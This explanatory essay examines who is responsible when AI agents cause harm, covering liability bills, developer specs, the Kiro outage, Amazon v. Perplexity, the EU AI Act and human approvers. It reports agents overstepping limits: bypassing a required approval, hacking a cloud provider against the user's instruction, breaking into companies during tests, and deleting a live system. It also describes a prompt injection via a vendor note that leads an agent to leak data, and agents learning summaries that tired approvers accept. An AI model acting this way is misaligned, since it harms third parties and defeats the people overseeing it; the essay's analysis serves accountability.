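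On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop developers or operators.

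"Had reason to know" is easier to prove than the standards Hawley proposed before the announcement. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he had written in the Washington Post that companies should be liable for designing agents recklessly, and that prosecutors should be able to charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to create safeguards. A trainer that never tested its model for hacking might escape a rule that required actual knowledge, but probably not one that required only reason to know. Some would find it troubling to send people to prison under a standard close to ordinary negligence.

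The standard for operators is less clear. MeriTalk's summary attributes recklessness to the agent, while Hawley's own account attributes it to the person who deploys the agent. Hawley's version would be much easier for a court to apply, because recklessness normally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and a judge would otherwise have to decide what that means for software.

The second proposal is the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on October 7 that the act would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says both proposals would create claims against developers and operators over hacking. Trahan's proposal was still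 a draft in October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), and its effect would depend largely on whether the final wording requires plaintiffs to prove fault.

Neither proposal had become law by November 18, when Crowell & Moring reviewed them. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even so, they would need Republican votes to override a veto from President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Hawley's support shows that such votes exist, but most of the other Republicans at the September hearing were more concerned about competition with China.

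Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model strict liability bill that applies only to catastrophic harm and only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. The bill would bar those companies from arguing that a model "acted on its own", an excuse that California's AB 316 already excludes in civil cases. Strict liability avoids disputes over what the trainer could foresee. Its drawback is that a careful company pays as much as a careless one for the same harm, although it should have to pay less often.

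### What trainers say about their own part

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how their models should behave. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude". It wants the model to trust Anthropic most, then operators (its term for businesses that build on the model, including integrators), and then users. The order isn't strict, because users have some protections that operators can't remove. Businesses that accept Anthropic's usage policies also take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms.

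OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions, and default guidelines. Text the model comes across while working, such as a web page or tool output, has no authority by default.

These rankings set out whose instructions a model should follow, but they don't commit either company to pay for harm. They still help an investigator because they record what the trainer was trying to build. If an agent obeys a command hidden in a web page, it has failed to meet OpenAI's own standard, and the company can't easily say that the model worked as intended. If the agent follows a legitimate instruction from the shop, the shop bears more of the responsibility.

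The kettle refusal falls somewhere between these cases. Anthropic's constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without instructions, and the invented shop never told its agent to refuse valid claims. The constitution also says that Claude should never help a business commit clearly illegal acts against users, and gives breaches of consumer protection law as an example. If the refund agent ran on Claude, its refusals would fall short of what Anthropic wanted, at least where the breach was clear. That would strengthen a moral complaint against the company, but the customer would still need a legal route to get her $60.

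Trainers describe their duties differently when they talk to governments. In September, the leading companies signed a voluntary White House document that says "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In October, Anthropic went further and circulated a draft federal law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. With a judge's approval, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. These duties are mostly to prevent harm and to be accountable to the public. A company can accept all of them and still use its contracts to make business customers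 "solely responsible" for the model's mistakes, as Dickinson Wright says one of the biggest providers has done.

### When the trainer runs the agent

A trainer that puts its own model to work is also the operator, so it can't say that someone else chose the task. Trainers do this constantly when they test their models. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta also had a test incident in 2026, which it blamed on Irregular,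 the outside firm evaluating its model.

In such cases, the trainer can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A company that tests whether a model can hack already suspects that it can, and has usually given the model a reason to try. If the test environment has an open connection, an attack on a real system is the kind of harm to expect. The dispute is then about safeguards. A misunderstanding may explain why a connection was open, but the trainer could have checked for open connections before starting the test. An automated check would have been a very small burden compared with the harm of break-ins at three companies.

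An outside evaluator may still be partly to blame. If it set the task, the permissions and the network connections, it was acting as an operator and should answer for that. The law often supports this division, because a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. The company can be liable, though, if the work is unusually dangerous or if the company itself was careless in choosing or instructing the contractor. Whether a test of hacking ability counts as unusually dangerous work is an open question. Either way, the trainer usually knows more than the evaluator about what its model has done before, and the evaluator can hardly prepare for behaviour it hasn't been told about.

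The Hawley–Murphy bill would affect these companies as both developers and operators. Meanwhile, plaintiffs are using older laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI defends itself by pointing to the technical report it published, its slower pace of development and a model it held back. These steps show accountability, but OpenAI's responsibility for the July breach depends on the care it took beforehand. Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar new models that lack safety measures approved by a third party. Naming Altman raises a further issue because he may have known very little about any one test.

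### The objection from general-purpose tools

Holding trainers liable may seem unfair when a product has so many uses. Nobody sues the maker of a spreadsheet program because a customer used it to plan a fraud, and a trainer knows even less about what each customer is doing. A trainer that had to pay for every misuse might make its model refuse many harmless requests, or sell only to large companies that could insure it. The problem would be worse for trainers that publish their models for anyone to download, because they can't watch how people use them or withdraw a dangerous version.

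The objection is most persuasive when a user deliberately asks for something harmful. A pending New York case, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, concerns a chatbot that allegedly altered photographs of a woman into sexually explicit images at users' request. As Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes, she has sued only the company that made the chatbot, and the complaint doesn't identify the users. Although the users asked for the images, the company decided which requests its model would refuse, and she can argue that a model that alters a real person's photograph in this way has a defective design.

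The comparison to a spreadsheet is often even weaker for agents because an agent, unlike a spreadsheet, chooses how to reach a target. The person who gives an agent a job may want something lawful, and the harm comes from the means the agent picks. Nobody at the invented shop, for example, wanted to cheat customers. An agent's tendency to choose badly may come from its training.

A liability law also need not hold the developer responsible for every misuse. In another model bill, the Future of Life Institute treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else substantially and unforeseeably alters the model. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider its human control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols, and how rigorously the developer tested it before release. The AI LEAD Act would also make deployers liable when they misuse a system and harm someone.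 Rules like these seem reasonable for dispositions that appear across many uses and that the trainer is best placed to find. They are harder to justify for a model that anyone can download and retrain, unless removing its safeguards was foreseeable and easy.

In the kettle case, the trainer therefore bears a fairly small part of the responsibility, because the integrator and the shop chose the memory and the reward that turned a general tendency into wrong refusals. It would bear more if its tests had shown agents refusing valid claims to meet a speed target and it had sold the model to integrators without telling them.

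## What the operator answers for

The invented shop owes the kettle customer her $60 under the contract of sale, whether a clerk or an AI agent refused her claim, and she can recover it without proving that anyone was careless. How much blame the shop deserves depends on the choices it made when it deployed the agent. Its legal position would be less clear if the agent had harmed a stranger, for example by breaking into another company's computers, because the shop has no contract with strangers.

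### What the operator chooses

An operator chooses the agent's task and how to measure success. The measure may not match the goal, as when a shop wants correct decisions on refunds but rewards fast ones. The operator also decides which systems the agent may read, change or delete, and what data it receives. Finally, the operator decides how large a decision the agent may make alone, who supervises it and when somebody must switch it off.

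Most of these choices appear in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote with lawyers from government, universities and industry. The operator errors it lists include using an agent for the wrong job and failing to test or monitor it periodically. The invented shop could have seen the rise in refusals, with almost no extra effort, by comparing each month with the first and not just with the one before. In its summary of the paper, the law firm Hogan Lovells warns that operators will find it hard to justify using agents in customer-facing roles with only the developer's basic safeguards.

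If an agent has the technical means to make a change without approval, an approval requirement is weaker than it looks, because the operator is relying on the agent to obey it. One member of the Singapore group described a real case in which an agent fixed a bug in a company's code. The head of engineering had to approve such changes before they went into the live product, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval and released the fix.

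### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to it. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also described a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool.

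In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The company denied that a second event had affected AWS. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default.

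Both accounts could be right. Amazon doesn't say in its public reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the newspaper's account is compatible with excessive permissions. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whatever the model chose. A more cautious model might have prevented this outage, but the permissions would still have let a person or a program run a bad command later. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, which is a change to permissions and supervision.

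Amazon's argument that any developer tool could have caused the same problem is less convincing. An experienced engineer with the same access would probably hesitate before deleting a live system. Operators lose that safeguard when they give an agent a person's permissions, so they may need to give it less access.

The evidence is also imperfect, since the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents about a later "trend of incidents" had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

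The dispute over the December outage matters more to the engineer than to customers. Amazon built the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service, so it has to answer to customers whichever account is correct.

### Borrowing from agency law

Agency law applies when one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of this law in the United States, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the program is not a legal agent. Courts could still borrow some of agency law's rules for AI agents.

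The simplest rule is actual authority. A principal is bound by an act if the agent reasonably believed, from what the principal said or did, that the principal wanted it. If a manager tells a clerk to settle claims of up to $200 and the clerk promises a customer $60, the shop must pay, even if the manager would have decided differently. The invented shop's written delegation could give its AI agent authority in the same way. A court would have trouble deciding what the software "reasonably believed", but it could ask how a reasonable person would have understood the instructions.

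Apparent authority protects outsiders when the agent exceeds its limits. Suppose the shop's AI agent promises a customer a $300 refund for a broken coffee machine, although the shop capped refunds at $200. The customer can't see the limit, and the shop has let the agent handle refunds in its name, so the shop would probably have to pay. A customer who tricks the agent into promising $10,000 for a kettle would lose, because she couldn't reasonably have believed that the shop had authorized it. This rule is fairly easy to apply to software, since it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider believed.

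A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act by accepting it afterwards. If the refund agent orders 50 replacement kettles without permission, and the manager finds out and sells them, the shop has accepted the purchase. She normally has to know the important facts first. A manager who never looks at the orders hasn't ratified them by staying silent, although a court may be less sympathetic if she avoided looking on purpose. The Singapore paper suggests that a company reviewing its agent's purchases only once a week negotiate a contractual right to cancel them within that week.

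The rule on employers goes further, because an employer has to pay for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. If a courier carelessly hits a cyclist while delivering a parcel, his employer is liable, but usually not if he was taking the van to the beach. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, victims could recover damages from an operator without proving that the operator itself had done anything wrong. Courts would first have to decide which acts count as part of the agent's work. Breaking into a delivery company's database to check a refund claim might count, since the agent was pursuing its task. The Singapore paper mentions an agent that started using computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which seems less likely to count because it looks unrelated to the agent's task.

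#### Where the analogy fails

Agency normally requires both sides to consent, and software can't consent. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue him for breaching those duties. Outsiders can often sue him too, for instance if he claimed authority he didn't have. An AI agent has no such duties and no money to pay damages.

The rule on employers also usually depends on a wrong by the employee. If software owes nobody a duty of care, it can't breach one, so there is no wrong for which the operator can be liable. A court could ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless, but that would extend the rule. The Singapore group agreed that AI agents aren't legal persons, looked briefly at agency law and decided to concentrate on contract and negligence.

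Responsibility is easier to settle for contracts, since most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Mistakes remain difficult, because the outcome may depend on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading platform's technical failure led a trader's program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform wanted to cancel the trades, arguing that the trader had known of the mistake. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading program, found that he hadn't known of any mistake, and upheld the trades. One judge dissented and would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have seen the price as an error.

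As the Singapore paper notes, the majority's approach suits programs that follow fixed rules. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may make a choice its programmer never considered. An operator could then deny knowledge of what its agent did, even if the mistake would have been obvious to a person.

### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is Workday, a company that sells software employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination.

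American laws against employment discrimination cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for Northern California held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent, because the customers had delegated to it the traditional hiring function of rejecting applicants. Under her reasoning, a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, since a spreadsheet only applies the criteria an employer gives it. She dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

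Judge Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the facts Mobley alleged were true. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

Employers would remain liable for their own hiring even if Mobley won, so the ruling only adds a possible defendant. The ruling is based on employment statutes that mention agents, so a court might not extend it to refunds. The Singapore paper cites the case on the question of whether companies that sell agents must now comply with such laws themselves.

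### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, concerns an agent that shops through its users' Amazon accounts. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser then communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, but Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*.

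Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on either claim because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers.

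The court reached this conclusion because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and because the assistant was helping the user and so was not Perplexity's own tool for getting in. The assistant couldn't be the one accessing Amazon either, since the statute refers to access by a person. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges, because the same statute applies in criminal cases.

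The court said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the result might change if an AI company had more control over its agent or its servers contacted the website directly. A company could therefore reduce its risk under the hacking law by routing traffic through the user's computer, although this makes little difference to its moral responsibility for what the agent does.

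The ruling may leave users more exposed. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon might now bring claims against users. Most people who ask an assistant to buy something have probably not checked whether the shop allows assistants to make purchases.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On September 10, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new complaint as relying on contract law. Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, a shopping agent from Meta, and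 told its users that unauthorized agents violate the terms they had accepted.

On December 1, the district judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity is liable.

### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

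Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The integrator is usually the provider of the finished agent. A company that builds an agent for its own staff or customers can be both provider and deployer.

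Most of the provider's and deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used to hire people or assess their credit. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system and design it so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The provider must also assess whether the system meets the requirements before selling it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and make sure that any data it controls is suitable. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities. If a high-risk system helps make decisions about people, the deployer generally has to tell them it is being used.

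A deployer, or anyone else, becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Deciding refund claims for a shop isn't on the Act's high-risk list, but if the invented shop started using its refund agent to rank job applicants, it would take on all the provider's duties for that use. The integrator would have to help with documents and information unless it had clearly ruled out turning the agent into a high-risk system. Ongoing changes to the agent's memory don't automatically count as a substantial modification if the original provider planned for them and covered them in its assessment.

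The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys. Other duties already apply. Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to tell integrators what their models can and can't do. Since August 2, 2026, providers of systems that talk to people have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

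Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, but the Act doesn't entitle victims to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make AI negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims therefore depend mainly on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive.

### The midnight class

The Singapore paper discusses a hypothetical case in which the operator's role is split. Company Y sells a personal assistant that can use a computer, and warns in its terms that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users are responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent a link to a document, hosted by cloud company Z, that contains her personal and credit card details. She tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive. Later, she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight.

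At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent recognizes that hacking Z would be high-impact and that it should ask Alice first. But she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it breaks into Z's servers. The attack causes more downtime for Z and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. Z and the customers want compensation.

In negligence, their first obstacle is the duty of care. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies involved, or by Alice, could foreseeably harm them. But Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship, and Y has none with Z or its customers. If Y owed them a duty, it might owe one to the whole world. Some members thought that companies with more control over an agent should be treated as closer to its victims. Another possible argument for closeness was that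 companies intend to sell agents to huge numbers of people and already fix security flaws for everyone's benefit.

If there is a duty, the care each party should have taken depends on what it controlled:

- The trainer could have taught the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and told Y about any remaining weaknesses.
- The company that supplied the browser tool is harder to blame, because the tool did exactly what the agent told it to do. It might have been expected to block websites known to be harmful, if the agent had used one.
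- Y could have tested whether its agent ignored instructions or broke the law, added safeguards and given Alice better ways to supervise it.
- Alice had to act like a reasonable non-technical user. She had told the agent to ask first, and expecting her to watch it constantly would defeat the purpose of having it.
- Z had taken the usual security measures. Had it not, a court might have reduced its compensation, and its customers might have had a claim against it.

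The customers whose documents leaked had no control over the agent and would only be claimants.

A court considers foreseeability again when it decides which losses the victims can recover. The group thought hacking was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant that people use for everyday chores. Others answered that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly. That answer is too general to settle whether a particular kind of harm was foreseeable. But the paper came out two months before the Hugging Face breach, and a company selling similar agents today would find it much harder to call hacking unforeseeable.

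The agent's written reasoning helps Alice on causation. It indicates that the agent considered her instruction and overrode it, so a better-worded instruction might have made no difference. But the reasoning may not reflect what produced the decision. The group expected difficulty separating the effects of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's request, and even more difficulty dividing the damages.

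The group did not decide that any of the parties was liable. Most members thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents, but the group recognized that the break-in in Alice's case could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Members discussed making some of the companies strictly liable, perhaps with a cap or only when agents serve consumers, but disagreed about whether this was suitable. The paper leaves who should pay for unforeseeable acts to further study, and suggests considering who was warned, who benefits from the agent and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. On that approach, Y's profits count against it, but its warning might count in its favour, even though Z and its customers never agreed to Y's terms.

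## What users and human approvers answer for

In the midnight-class case, Alice was asleep when her agent broke into the cloud company's servers. If her phone had woken her with the message "Document service unavailable. Restore access?" and she had tapped yes, the companies would point to her approval, and she would reply that nobody had mentioned hacking. She would have been able to stop the agent, but she wouldn't have known what she was approving.

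### When a click counts as a decision

An approver needs enough information to see what will happen if she agrees, and enough time to take it in. She also has to be competent to judge it, which rules out asking a marketing manager to approve changes to a database. She must be able to refuse without a penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar test called tracing, which a system passes if an investigator can trace its behaviour to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

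An approver's power to refuse is easy to overlook because companies rarely write down the penalty for refusing. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that a few weeks before the Kiro outage, Amazon set a target for engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Such a target doesn't forbid engineers to overrule the tool, but it gives them a reason to use it even on a job where they distrust it.

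These conditions all come in degrees, so an approver who only partly meets them may still deserve some blame. She may also be at fault for approving something she knows she can't judge, at least if she could have said so.

### A clerk with 72 seconds

Suppose the clerk at the invented shop has one eight-hour shift to confirm a batch of 400 refusals. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so she has

28,800 / 400 = 72 seconds

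for each refusal if she never takes a break. In that time she has to open the claim, look at the receipt, check the order, read the agent's reason and decide.

Lack of time may not be the clerk's main problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or reject actions that an agent proposed. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the forbidden actions. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps took 39 seconds and approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action, took 33 seconds and approved 24%, though the difference between the last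 two groups could be due to chance. The extra information clearly helped, but volunteers who had it still approved between about a quarter and a third of the forbidden actions, and they took about half the time the clerk has.

Suppose 20 of the 400 refusals at the invented shop are wrong. If the clerk did as well as the best group in the experiment, she would miss about 5 of them. She would also overturn about 54 of the 380 correct refusals, because that group rejected 14% of legitimate actions. She would probably do worse, since mistakes are much rarer in her batch than in the experiment and she has to make 400 decisions instead of 12.

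Now suppose she must fill in a five-minute form each time she overturns a refusal. Overturning 69 of them (15 wrong ones and 54 correct ones) would take almost six hours of her shift. The shop has made it very hard for her to disagree with the agent, even though nobody has told her to agree. If she also sees only the agent's one-line reason, and not the receipt, she deserves little blame for the mistakes she misses. She would deserve more if she confirmed the whole batch without reading it, or noticed that the agent was refusing good claims and told nobody. The customers would normally claim against the shop, not her, but she could still lose her job.

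### The moral crumple zone

The clerk's name appears next to every refusal she confirmed, which makes her easy to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person can take the blame for an automated system she had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

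One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, although a pilot has to point it down to recover from a stall. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

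American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish agrees that they made mistakes, but she points out that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Under the certification rules, the autopilot counted as working properly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

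Operators aren't always blamed. Elish notes that the public heard about the Therac-25 overdoses nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

#### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, didn't approve each manoeuvre, but Uber relied on her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

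The federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and had switched off the car's original emergency braking. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Among the contributing factors, they listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works).

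The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but prosecutors had to decide whether to charge anyone. In 2019, a county attorney in Arizona found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Her lawyers had argued that Uber should share the responsibility because it hadn't required a second employee in the car and had deactivated the emergency braking (IoT World Today, *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*).

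In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticizes the NTSB for naming Vasquez as the probable cause of the crash. He thinks a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the same route 72 times without trouble. This goes a little too far, because getting bored is different from looking at a phone for long periods. Vasquez could see the road and was free to brake and knew how, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber chose to depend on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, which people do badly. The case resembles a moral crumple zone because prosecutors charged only her, even though Uber had made a mistake like hers much more likely.

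### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount contradictory information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow the system's advice when it is wrong and miss problems that the system doesn't flag. Experts do this too. In a 2020 study that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions, so an employer can take steps to reduce it.

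Agents make checking harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. Eventually the user stops paying attention to the requests, which the article calls approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the skills she needs to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already observed in 1983 that people who supervise an automated system are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

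Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train their agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. The risk is plausible, but the article, a position paper, doesn't show that it has happened. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from programmers' accounts of their own experience.

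Its proposed remedy, "cognitive scaffolding", combines changes to the software with changes to the approver's job. At the invented shop, the clerk would look at a claim and record her own decision before seeing the agent's. When a lot of money was involved, the software might prompt her to state the assumption behind her approval. She would take regular breaks, rotate to other work and sometimes decide claims without the agent to keep her skills. The shop would also stop rewarding her for speed.

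The shop could also plant known mistakes in her batch. If it planted ten and she missed six, she would need a break, more training or a different job. The result would also affect who is to blame, because the shop could no longer claim it had trusted her to catch the agent's mistakes. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results for other purposes.

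All this takes more than 72 seconds per claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends choosing where to require a human decision based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. If the shop in the example sent the clerk only the 80 most doubtful refusals, she would have six minutes for each. The other 320 would have no human approval, but the shop could no longer claim that she had approved them.

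Some object to the article that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent takes actions someone has to authorize, whereas a search engine returns pages for someone to read. Others think better displays and logs will solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this view, since the best display cut forbidden approvals by more than half. But their volunteers worked for only about 20 minutes, and no display will keep a clerk alert for a whole shift.

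### Approving every step but not the result

Even an attentive approver can agree to every step without agreeing to the result. Huang argues that users authorize tasks, agents choose the operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record might list 47 approvals without showing what result the approved steps would produce together.

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks the user to approve sending the file to the auditor. She has already approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name is unremarkable. If she says yes, the auditor gets the raw data, not just the totals she wanted to send. She is hardly to blame, because the request didn't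 show her where the file came from. Most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the hidden instructions and whoever designed an approval request without that information.

Showing the history doesn't always help. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the display arranged around consequences.

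#### The Replit deletion

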